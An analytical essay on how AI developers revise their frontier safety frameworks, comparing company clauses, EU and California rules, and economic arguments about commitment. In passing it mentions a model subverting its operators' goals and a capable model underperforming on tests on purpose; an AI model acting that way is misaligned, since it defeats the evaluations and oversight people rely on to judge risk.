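# Revision Clauses in AI Safety Frameworks: Adaptation or Loophole

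## What is a revision clause in an AI safety framework?

An AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and contain catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over the system. A revision clause is the part of the framework that covers when the developer may change it, for what reasons, on whose authority and how openly. Developers include such clauses because they write frameworks for models that do not exist yet and expect to get some things wrong. The clause can also let a developer get out of a promise that has become burdensome.

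METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Companies give these documents different names, such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic), Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) and Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind).

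*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides a typical framework into four components: how the developer identifies the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, how it tests for the abilities involved, which safety measures it considers adequate at each level of ability, and how it will make sure that its staff follow the policy and keep it effective. Revision belongs to the last component. Much of what companies promise in these frameworks remains voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them. A study cited in the same report found that companies have a mixed record on earlier voluntary promises.

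All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain some language about updating, but only eight set conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments. These are promises that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer will have stated safeguards in place or stop work. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, explains it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as filtering misuse, monitoring what a model does, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

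Tarn, an invented company, worries that one of its models might coach a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. It cannot test this with a real pathogen, so it recruits volunteers with a general science education and no laboratory experience, gives them a harmless microbe that is about as hard to work with, and counts how many finish the job with the model's help. Tarn's framework sets the threshold at one volunteer in ten. For any model that reaches it, Tarn promises filters that stop skilled testers from getting the dangerous advice out of the model, and security that would stop a criminal group from stealing the weights. It needs both safeguards because a thief who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. If either is missing, Tarn will not release the model and will stop training stronger ones until the safeguard is ready.

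In spring, a new model helps 4 per cent of the volunteers finish the task, and Tarn takes no action. In autumn, its successor helps 12 per cent finish. The filters hold up, but the security work needs another six months. Tarn must now shelve a finished product and halt its next training run while its competitors keep selling. The commitment binds only at this point, when it forces the company to do something costly that it would otherwise not do. Until then it had cost Tarn little more than the trials.

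That delay between making a promise and having to keep it is part of the appeal. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends if-then commitments as a compromise between people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who expect them late or never, because the second group gives up almost nothing by agreeing. The delay also means that a company has to keep its promise long after making it, possibly under other managers and in a harder market. During its six months, Tarn could rewrite the framework instead of waiting, and the revision clause determines how easily it can do so.

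### The five parts of a revision clause

Suppose Tarn's clause has these terms. The company reviews the framework every twelve months and within sixty days of a serious incident. A review may change thresholds and safeguards, but the changes do not apply to models already in testing. The safety officer proposes changes and the board approves them. Tarn publishes the new text thirty days before it takes effect. It keeps every old version online, with a written reason for each change and a redline, a copy that marks every addition and deletion.

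Each sentence there covers one part of the clause: what triggers a revision, what the revision may change, who approves it, what notice outsiders get, and what record the company keeps. Removing any part would change Tarn's position in autumn. Without a stated trigger, Tarn could revise the text whenever it liked, including the week after the bad result. If revisions could apply to models already in testing, Tarn could move the threshold for the model that had just crossed it. If the chief executive alone approved revisions, the person accountable for the missed launch would also decide whether to keep the rule. If notice came only after a change took effect, staff, regulators and journalists could complain about the change but could not object beforehand.

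The record also matters because people lose track of what the old text contained. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks and found nine files that the developers had replaced with changed text under the same web address or version label. Most of the changes were trivial, but Zhu judged two material.

Some of the revision clauses that METR has gathered specify a proposer, an approving body and a changelog, while others consist of a sentence or two promising that the framework will develop with the technology.

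### Scheduled reviews, triggered reviews, living documents and escape clauses

A scheduled review happens at a fixed interval, usually a year, whether or not anything has happened, so a company can reconsider its rules without anyone first admitting to a problem. The timing can also be bad. A yearly review may come too late if a model gains a dangerous ability in month two, and a company that expects trouble in month eleven may use the upcoming review to loosen its rules.

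An evidence-triggered review is due after a specified event, such as an incident, a new capability, or a safeguard failure. Alaga and colleagues similarly suggest that frameworks should state the conditions under which they are valid and name points at which the company must update them before development or deployment proceeds. Such a review is more useful the more precisely the company describes the event. There is little room to dispute whether "a safeguard fails an outside test" has occurred, but "significant technological developments" could describe any month of the past three years.

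Many frameworks include a looser statement that they are living documents. OpenAI (2023) used the phrase in the first version of its Preparedness Framework and admitted that its risk thresholds were speculative and would need refining, which was candid and probably right for a first attempt. Unlike a review clause, though, the phrase doesn't require a company to look at its rules again. It only allows the company to make them stricter or weaker at any time. Companies do use this freedom. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

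Unlike all of these, the escape clause only lets a developer lower its own requirements. It applies under stated conditions, usually that a competitor has gone ahead without equivalent safeguards. The argument for it is that a careful company that stops while a careless one carries on may lose its lead without making anybody safer. The Carnegie Endowment primer proposes wording that would let a company drop its commitments altogether once an actor who does not share them comes close to building more capable models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is narrower, requiring that another developer has actually released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also commits to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more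 protective level. The same announcement also calls the framework a living document, which gives OpenAI a second, much less conditional way to lower its requirements.

A developer can use an escape clause without revising its framework. The framework already states the lower requirement and the condition under which it applies. An outsider comparing versions of the framework would therefore see no change when the developer lowered its protections.

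### Breach, exception and reinterpretation

Revision is one of several ways a commitment can lose its force, and the others leave different traces. In the Tarn example, the company reaches autumn with a 12 per cent result and unfinished security. If it revises its framework, it publishes a new text with a threshold of, say, 15 per cent, which applies to this model and every later one. Outsiders can at least see that the rule has changed.

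If Tarn releases the model without revising its framework, it has broken a rule that is still in force. Several companies give employees a channel for reporting noncompliance, and California's law carries fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. They also find that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause in development. A breach is very hard to prove when a company promised only to consider a pause.

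Tarn could instead grant an exception, with the safety officer signing a waiver that lets the company release this one model with weaker security for six months. The rule would still apply to the next model. If a framework openly provides for waivers and specifies who may sign them, using one is honest enough. The number of waivers still matters, because a company that grants one for every launch has in effect revised its framework.

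Reinterpretation leaves the fewest traces. Tarn's framework refers to "novices". Someone on the testing team notes that several successful volunteers had once taken a university biology course, argues that they were never novices in the intended sense, and recalculates the result at 8 per cent. The framework's wording hasn't changed and no one has signed a waiver, so Tarn can say in good faith that it kept its promise, and it may be right about the volunteers. Alaga and colleagues describe the underlying weakness, which is that two people can read an imprecise commitment and disagree about what the company has promised. A strict revision clause doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because a company that can't easily change the wording has more reason to reinterpret it.

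### Loosening and tightening

A change loosens a framework if the new text requires less of the developer than the old text in the same situation, and tightens it if the new text requires more. The situation includes the model, the test result, and the safeguards that the company has ready.

It is often clear whether a revision weakens a commitment. If Tarn replaces "will stop training" with "will consider stopping", it has loosened the rule. Zhu's coding scheme ranks verbs by strength, with "must" and "will" at the top, then "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and recommendations at the bottom. Zhu counts a change to any of six things as material: the strength of the verb, the scope of the commitment, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how much the company discloses, and what consequence follows. A company can also delete a commitment, or move it to a companion document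 with a different status.

Other changes tighten one requirement and loosen another. Suppose Tarn used to require both filters and strong weight security for a model that helps 10 per cent of volunteers finish the task, but now requires filters at 5 per cent and strong weight security at 20 per cent.

| Volunteers who succeed | Old framework | New framework | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | nothing | filters | tighter |
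| 15% | filters and weight security | filters | looser |
| 30% | filters and weight security | filters and weight security | none |

Tarn can truthfully announce that it has added a threshold and that safeguards now begin at half the old level. But if its next model will land near 15 per cent, the revision's practical effect is to spare the company its security bill. Whether the change loosens anything that matters depends on where the next few models fall, and Tarn can estimate that far better than its readers can.

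Suppose that Tarn's framework lists its security controls: weights only on isolated machines, two people to approve any access, hardware keys for staff, and a break-in test by an outside firm every quarter. Tarn then replaces the list with a promise to protect weights so that criminal groups are unlikely to steal them. This could be a tightening. Attackers may have found a way around all four controls, in which case Tarn could have lost the weights while complying with the old text. But an outsider could, at least in principle, check whether Tarn followed the list, and the new sentence lets Tarn drop the quarterly test whenever it judges the remaining controls sufficient. Whether the change tightens or loosens the framework depends on who decides if the company has achieved the outcome. The wording of the old list also matters. Zhu treats a list that follows "including" as part of the rule,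 so that dropping an item counts as a material change, and a list that follows "for example" as only an illustration.

Changes that strengthen a commitment in some ways and weaken it in others are common enough to affect any tally. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu judged material, he flagged 54 as mixed, a little over one in six. His rules count every mixed change as a weakening, which is a defensible choice but not the only one. The figure is best treated as approximate, because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded the changes independently. A redline shows what changed but does not settle the direction of a change. In one revision of Anthropic's policy that Zhu traced in full, the redline marked all five material changes, but nothing the company published stated the direction of two of them.

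The wording of a revision clause therefore cannot show why a developer changes a commitment. Tarn may rewrite its threshold because a year of trials has shown that the old one measured the wrong thing, or because the product is ready and the security work is late, and the two revisions could look identical on paper. Stelling and colleagues observe that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakening of commitments. The remaining questions are whether developers have used these clauses to adapt or to escape their commitments, and whether any procedure can let them correct mistakes while making it hard to drop a commitment once it starts to constrain them.

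## What must a developer do before it changes its framework?

In most cases, a few senior people inside the company must agree to the change, and then the developer publishes the new text. California and the European Union also require the developer to explain the change, and the European rules require it to show the change to a regulator, but neither set of rules gives anyone outside the company a vote.

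### What companies require of themselves

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has three sentences on changing the policy at the end of its governance section. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect, records the differences in a changelog and keeps the current version on its website.

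The revision clause of Tarn, the invented company, was fuller than Anthropic's. Anthropic's policy sets no date for reviewing its own text and names no event that forces a review. The officer proposes updates "as needed", and any part of the policy can be revised. Anthropic may publish a revision on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. The changelog has to record what changed, but the clause doesn't require Anthropic to give reasons. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic kept to its procedural commitments. That reviewer could report that the board never voted on a revision, but judging whether the board voted wisely is outside the review's scope.

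Anthropic does more in practice than its clause demands. Its changelog explains most revisions, sometimes at length, and its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, can add more explanation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes to two thresholds. Anthropic's online version list (2026) has redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would mark nearly every line and may not help, but a reader who wants to know which promises disappeared in February 2026 has to compare the two texts by hand.

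The other large developers' clauses are also short. The table gives them as they stood in the versions named in its first column.

| Framework | When the company reviews it | Who decides on a change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | no fixed date | the board, after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | at least once a year | company leadership, on advice from an internal safety group |
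| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | at least once a year, and sooner if the framework or the company's adherence to it looks materially undermined | the clause names nobody |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | every six months | the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before adoption |
| Amazon (February 2025) | at least once a year, and after significant technological developments | the clause names nobody |

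None of the five clauses sets a notice period or calls for outside review of a change before it takes effect. Microsoft's clause states more openly than most that progress in testing and safeguards may make some requirements unnecessary as well as add new ones.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), proposed changes go through the same process as decisions about safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's safety leaders, makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. An appendix records what changed from the first version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on that appendix as a changelog because it is incomplete. A company can choose what to leave out of its own changelog, which is harder to do with a redline.

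A change clause also applies only once the company accepts that it is changing something. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in one of its tests without revising the policy. The old wording was ambiguous, and on one reading it required a revision. Anthropic believed the new test was stronger, which may well be true, but the company itself decided that the stricter reading did not apply. Under version 3.4 the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes updates, which must go to the board and into the changelog, and also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which need not.

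Some readers had thought the policy was much more binding than it was. An Anthropic employee's personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), says that the company could always revise the policy and had always included language about revising key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post acknowledges that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later change.

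### The Seoul commitments and the EU Code

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 addressed revision in two sentences. They say their approaches may evolve, and they promise to be open about changes through public updates that include their reasons. The commitments set no deadline and name no body to receive complaints. In paragraph IV, the companies also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the wording on revision also applies to them.

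The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for companies whose models are capable enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risks. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must assess its framework every twelve months, counting from the day it places the model on the market. It must do so earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has undermined, or will undermine, the framework or the company's adherence to it. The Code's examples include a serious incident or near miss, safeguards that have become much less effective, and a model whose abilities have changed.

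The assessment must cover both whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The company must review each time it failed to follow the framework since the last assessment, and explain why. A company that wants to rewrite a commitment it has missed must therefore also explain the miss. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog entry that explains how and why the text changed. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the EU's AI Office access to the full, unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update.

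Suppose Tarn had signed the Code and then raised its threshold from 10 to 15 per cent of volunteers. The AI Office would have the new text, with Tarn's reasons, about a week after the company adopted it. The public might see less, because the Code calls for companies to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Tarn would still have to defend the change itself. Under the Code, signatories should keep their frameworks at least state of the art and show that the risks of their models are acceptable. An official could accept everything in Tarn's changelog and still conclude that a model that helps 12 per cent of beginners complete the task needs better security than Tarn has.

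The Code is voluntary, but companies sign it because it gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

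### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), its framework duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, the framework must describe how the company will revisit and update it, including any criteria that trigger an update. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified text and a justification within 30 days.

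Those 30 days follow the change, so Tarn could raise its threshold on a Monday, release the model on the Tuesday and publish its justification the next month. California does require a transparency report when a model comes out. According to the National Law Review, the report gives the release date, the kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Tarn could truthfully write in its summary that 12 per cent of volunteers succeeded and that the threshold is 15 per cent.

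The law also makes revision more attractive than breach. If Tarn released the model while the 10 per cent threshold still stood, it would violate its own framework, and the attorney general, who alone can sue under section 22757.15, could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If Tarn rewrites the threshold first, the same release complies, and Tarn need only publish the new text and a justification. This is still better than breaking the rule in silence, because outsiders get a document they can challenge.

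The statute doesn't define "material modification". Zhu's test for a material change would cover many revisions, but a company may define the term more narrowly. Anthropic's changelog entry for version 3.1 could be used to argue either that the update was material or that it wasn't. Anthropic describes the changes there as mostly clarifications and not significant in substance, but adds that the change to the threshold for automated research "involves some substantive changes".

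SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. If Tarn raised the threshold only to ship the model but cited improved measurement in its published justification, the justification itself could break the law, though proving this would require the emails that showed Tarn's motive.

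New York's RAISE Act, in Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, and like that law, it requires developers to review their frameworks yearly and publish material modifications with a justification. Its maximum penalties are higher, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

No regulator appears to have publicly questioned a revision yet. Regulators have had little time to do so, since California's duties are less than a year old, the Commission's enforcement powers date from August, and New York's law has not taken effect. Another obstacle is that the documents companies revise most prominently may not be the ones the law covers.

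### One framework for the law and another for the company

Anthropic wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. Anthropic said the document would also cover other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

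Companies have a decent argument for keeping two documents. If every sentence of a policy exposes a company to a fine, its lawyers will cut the ambitious ones. A voluntary policy can set goals the company might miss, and the public is better off knowing them. But the duty to publish a justification within 30 days then clearly applies only to the compliance document. Anthropic could weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy, leave the compliance framework alone, and argue that SB 53 required nothing of it.

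A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy states that "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning there rather than any statutory sense, and that the company deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. That wording helps Anthropic if it changes the policy, but California might not accept the separation. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and much of the policy fits on a natural reading. Any dispute over a change to the voluntary policy would probably begin with that definition.

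In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has already shown it will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real", and he worries that companies could game any legal duty to report on risk in the same way. That seems a little unfair to Anthropic, which announced the arrangement openly, but it is a fair warning about companies that might copy it. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 ensures developers can't quietly abandon their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. That is roughly right for commitments in a compliance framework, but whether a company can quietly abandon commitments in a voluntary policy depends on its own change clause.

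### Loosening, outside approval and timing

California, New York and the Seoul commitments impose the same requirements, including for documentation, whether a developer loosens or tightens its framework. The EU Code comes closest to distinguishing the two, since a sufficiently weak framework would no longer be state of the art, but it has no separate procedure for changes that lower protection.

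Anthropic's policy does distinguish strengthening from weakening in three places outside the change clause. For chemical and biological weapons, the company promises to keep its current protections or replace them with equally or more robust ones. When it changes a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it must report noteworthy changes and make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting ones do not significantly increase risk. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of goals that now contains many of its concrete plans, and Anthropic "will strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it could not achieve it.

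The third promise addresses the abuse that worries critics of revision clauses, but Anthropic calls the Roadmap's goals public goals rather than hard commitments, and the policy doesn't specify who must approve a change to them. Anthropic keeps better records for the Roadmap than for the policy itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the old text of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One entry covers a goal of building an internal method that matches outside bug-hunters at finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. The entry preserves the original wording, the target date of 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's explanation of why it considered the goal complete in October 2026, so readers can compare the goal with the claimed result on one page.

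These promises are only as secure as the procedure for removing them, and in Anthropic's policy that procedure is the same for every sentence. The board could delete the sentence about equally robust safeguards by the same vote that approves a spelling correction.

Developers also don't need outside approval to change their frameworks, though Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes close to providing it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a risky model largely by comparing itself with competitors, both the Trust and the board must approve the report. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so the Trust could block such a report but not a revision that made those reports unnecessary.

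None of these rules stops a company from changing a threshold that one of its models is about to reach. Under Anthropic's framework, for example, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research counts as "highly capable". That can require an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, and it triggers commitments to delay development under certain competitive conditions. Changing the threshold's definition therefore also changes when these duties apply.

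Anthropic revised that threshold on 8 July 2026. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its share offering that it had determined the research threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The sequence shows that the change clause permitted an edit at a time when, in the later view of outside reviewers, the line might have been very near. It doesn't prove evasion, since a company trying to avoid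 the threshold would be unlikely to announce four months later that it had met it.

OpenAI was in a comparable position in August. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks. In 2025, OpenAI said that a model at that level needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release. Nothing in the framework required OpenAI to wait before changing it. But a ban on all changes at such a moment would also have kept OpenAI from adding protections.

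### Would Amodei's proposals limit revision?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline has five elements: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors without humans in the loop), and pacing the frontier. None of them is a rule about how a company may change its own framework.

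The fifth could still matter a great deal. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes it as safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the proposal would make it possible to block the training or use of a model whose abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. If a statute or an agency sets those limits, a company can't use its revision clause to change them. If the law instead refers to each company's own thresholds, the clause becomes more important than it is today, because a change of wording would decide whether the government may step in.

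Embedded evaluators might also help. Amodei wants them to have access like an employee's, so they could see a revision while the company was still drafting it, if that access included policy drafts. Mowshowitz writes that the labs are already falling short of full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The future of California's rule is less clear. Amodei argues in his essay that federal law should be primarily a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas, which would leave the 30-day justification in place. InfoCom reports that he also argues that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), written a few weeks earlier, describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident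 reporting. The bill would make developers publish safety plans, but the law firm's summary mentions no rule about changing them. Whether the bill would override SB 53's rule on modifications depends on wording that Anthropic had so far shared only with members of Congress.

Anthropic has voluntarily postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, to strengthen the protection of the model's weights and improve its alignment. It also plans to try out a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on future ones. Amodei hopes to formalise these voluntary steps over time, and he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy contains no waiting period, so unless Anthropic adds one, it can shorten or abandon the 14-day wait without the board vote and changelog entry that a revision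 requires.

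## Why might a developer need to revise its commitments, and why might it abuse that power?

Developers write their commitments long before they have to keep them, and the arguments for and against letting them revise those commitments both start from this fact.

### The argument for revision

1. Researchers do not yet understand catastrophic AI risks, or the tests for them, well enough to specify years ahead what a future model will need.
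2. Some commitments that a developer fixes today will therefore turn out to be wrong.
3. Keeping a wrong commitment wastes effort or leaves a danger uncovered.
4. So a developer should be free to revise its commitments as it learns.

There is good evidence that test results are hard to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model over a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy, writes that the company switched on stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls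 this a grey zone and expects companies to spend a long time in it.

Karnofsky's example of wasted effort concerns security. Anthropic's old policy pushed the company to protect its model weights, and staff concentrated on a few measures, above all limits on how much data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it drew people away from duller security work that would have helped against many more kinds of attack.

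A fixed list of dangers can miss some, such as an AI system trying to subvert the goals of the people running it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out that Anthropic's policy gave this as an example of a future risk only a couple of months before Anthropic published a paper demonstrating the behaviour in its own model. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers are among the most pessimistic about advanced AI.

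The first three premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion claims more than they support. They show that somebody should be able to correct a framework, not that the developer should do it alone. They also give a company reason to loosen its commitments only when those commitments waste effort. A company that has overlooked a danger needs to tighten its rules, which a ban on loosening would still allow. Ignorance can also justify more caution, as Collman and colleagues argue. A test shows the least that a model can do, since a better prompt or further training may bring out more, and a capable model might underperform on purpose. Collman and colleagues conclude that companies should leave a margin for what their tests miss.

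### The argument against leaving revision to the developer

1. An if-then commitment costs little until a model comes near the threshold, and then it costs a great deal.
2. The developer's temptation to loosen the commitment is therefore strongest near the threshold.
3. The developer itself decides whether to loosen it.
4. So loosening is likeliest in the very cases for which the developer made the commitment.

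The invented company Tarn faced the cost of its commitments all at once, when it had to shelve a finished product for six months. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), rivals can also undercut a company that spends on safety, so it faces pressure to loosen its commitments even when no threshold is close. The paper examines Anthropic's revision of May 2025 and finds that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. California has since begun to require justifications for some revisions.

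Evidence for the conclusion is thinner. Zhu found that 75 per cent of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. He also checked whether readers could have identified each change from the company's own account of the revision. They could not have identified 70 per cent of the weakenings and 52 per cent of the strengthenings. The share they would have missed was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs of versions he compared.

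Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs leave out some changes. The people who write them may know only about the changes they intended, in which case unfavourable changes would be no more likely to be left out than others. Or organisations may present themselves publicly in a way that differs from what they do, and so leave out unfavourable changes in particular. His figures fit the second explanation better, but they do not show how close each company was to a threshold when it made the change. A company that had aimed too high in its first draft would also loosen its commitments more than it tightened them. Stelling and colleagues add that a company may simplify its public text while strengthening what it does internally.

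Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, says that every AI company he can recall promising to do something safe and expensive in the future broke its promise when the time came. He makes one exception for Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google with the promise of an ethics board. Yudkowsky is relying on his own recollection, and he had expected the promises to fail.

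### Why sincere promises fail

Any of this can happen even if the developer is honest. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule, even if it wants only the public good and knows the effects of its actions.

Suppose society would be better off if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. People would stay away if they believed the government would never build dams there. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find the dams worth building, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if everyone may copy it, but people would invent less if the government always allowed copying.

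The general argument has two periods. What people do in the first depends on what they expect the government to do in the second. By the second period, those choices are fixed, so the government picks the best policy from there and ignores how expectations of that policy affected people's earlier choices. The policy it picks matches the best overall plan only if those choices did not depend on expectations or made no difference to the outcome. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the government will later want to depart from the plan that was best at the start.

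In the AI case, the people who act on expectations are legislators, recruits, rival companies and critics. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts that the policy played some role in recruitment but disputes the point about regulation, because the company hoped that laws would copy its commitments. Either way, a developer that reaches its threshold has already had these benefits, and a legislator who held back in 2023 cannot go back and act. The developer compares the burden of keeping the safeguard with what it would lose from then on by dropping it, and may honestly conclude that dropping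 it is best.

Unlike Kydland and Prescott's government, which has no interests of its own, a developer pays for the safeguard and bears only part of the harm. This strengthens the case for binding the developer. But Kydland and Prescott also set uncertainty aside, so their result gives little help when the rule itself may be wrong. They stress that policymakers should have rules because of how choices work over time, not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". They suggest making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by having Congress pass them two years before they take effect.

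### Escape clauses that cost something to use

The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same action in all circumstances from rules whose prescribed action depends on the circumstances. An if-then commitment is the second type. A company that could list every circumstance in advance would never need to revise its commitments.

The political scientist Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, explains why policymakers cannot write a commitment that suits every future situation. Economies change, models of them turn out wrong, and policymakers know only that something unforeseen will happen. She imagines a government that tells its central bank to hold inflation at 2 per cent. That target would be a mistake in a war or a bank run, so the government would like to allow exceptions when circumstances justify them. But it might then use an approaching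 election as a justification.

Lohmann had offered a solution in a 1992 model. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The government can overrule the banker but suffers a penalty if it does. In ordinary times overruling isn't worth the penalty, so the banker keeps inflation low. When a very large shock hits, overruling would be worth it, so the banker gives way. With the right banker and the right penalty, this works better than a rigid rule or full discretion.

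In her later article, Lohmann argues that when people can abolish an institution they made, an audience imposes the penalty for doing so. A man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him can later dispute what he promised, but he can't do that after a church wedding in front of both families.

Voters notice a devaluation but cannot follow monetary policy in detail, so their punishments are crude. A small group of specialists can follow the detail and excuse a broken target when the circumstances justify it.

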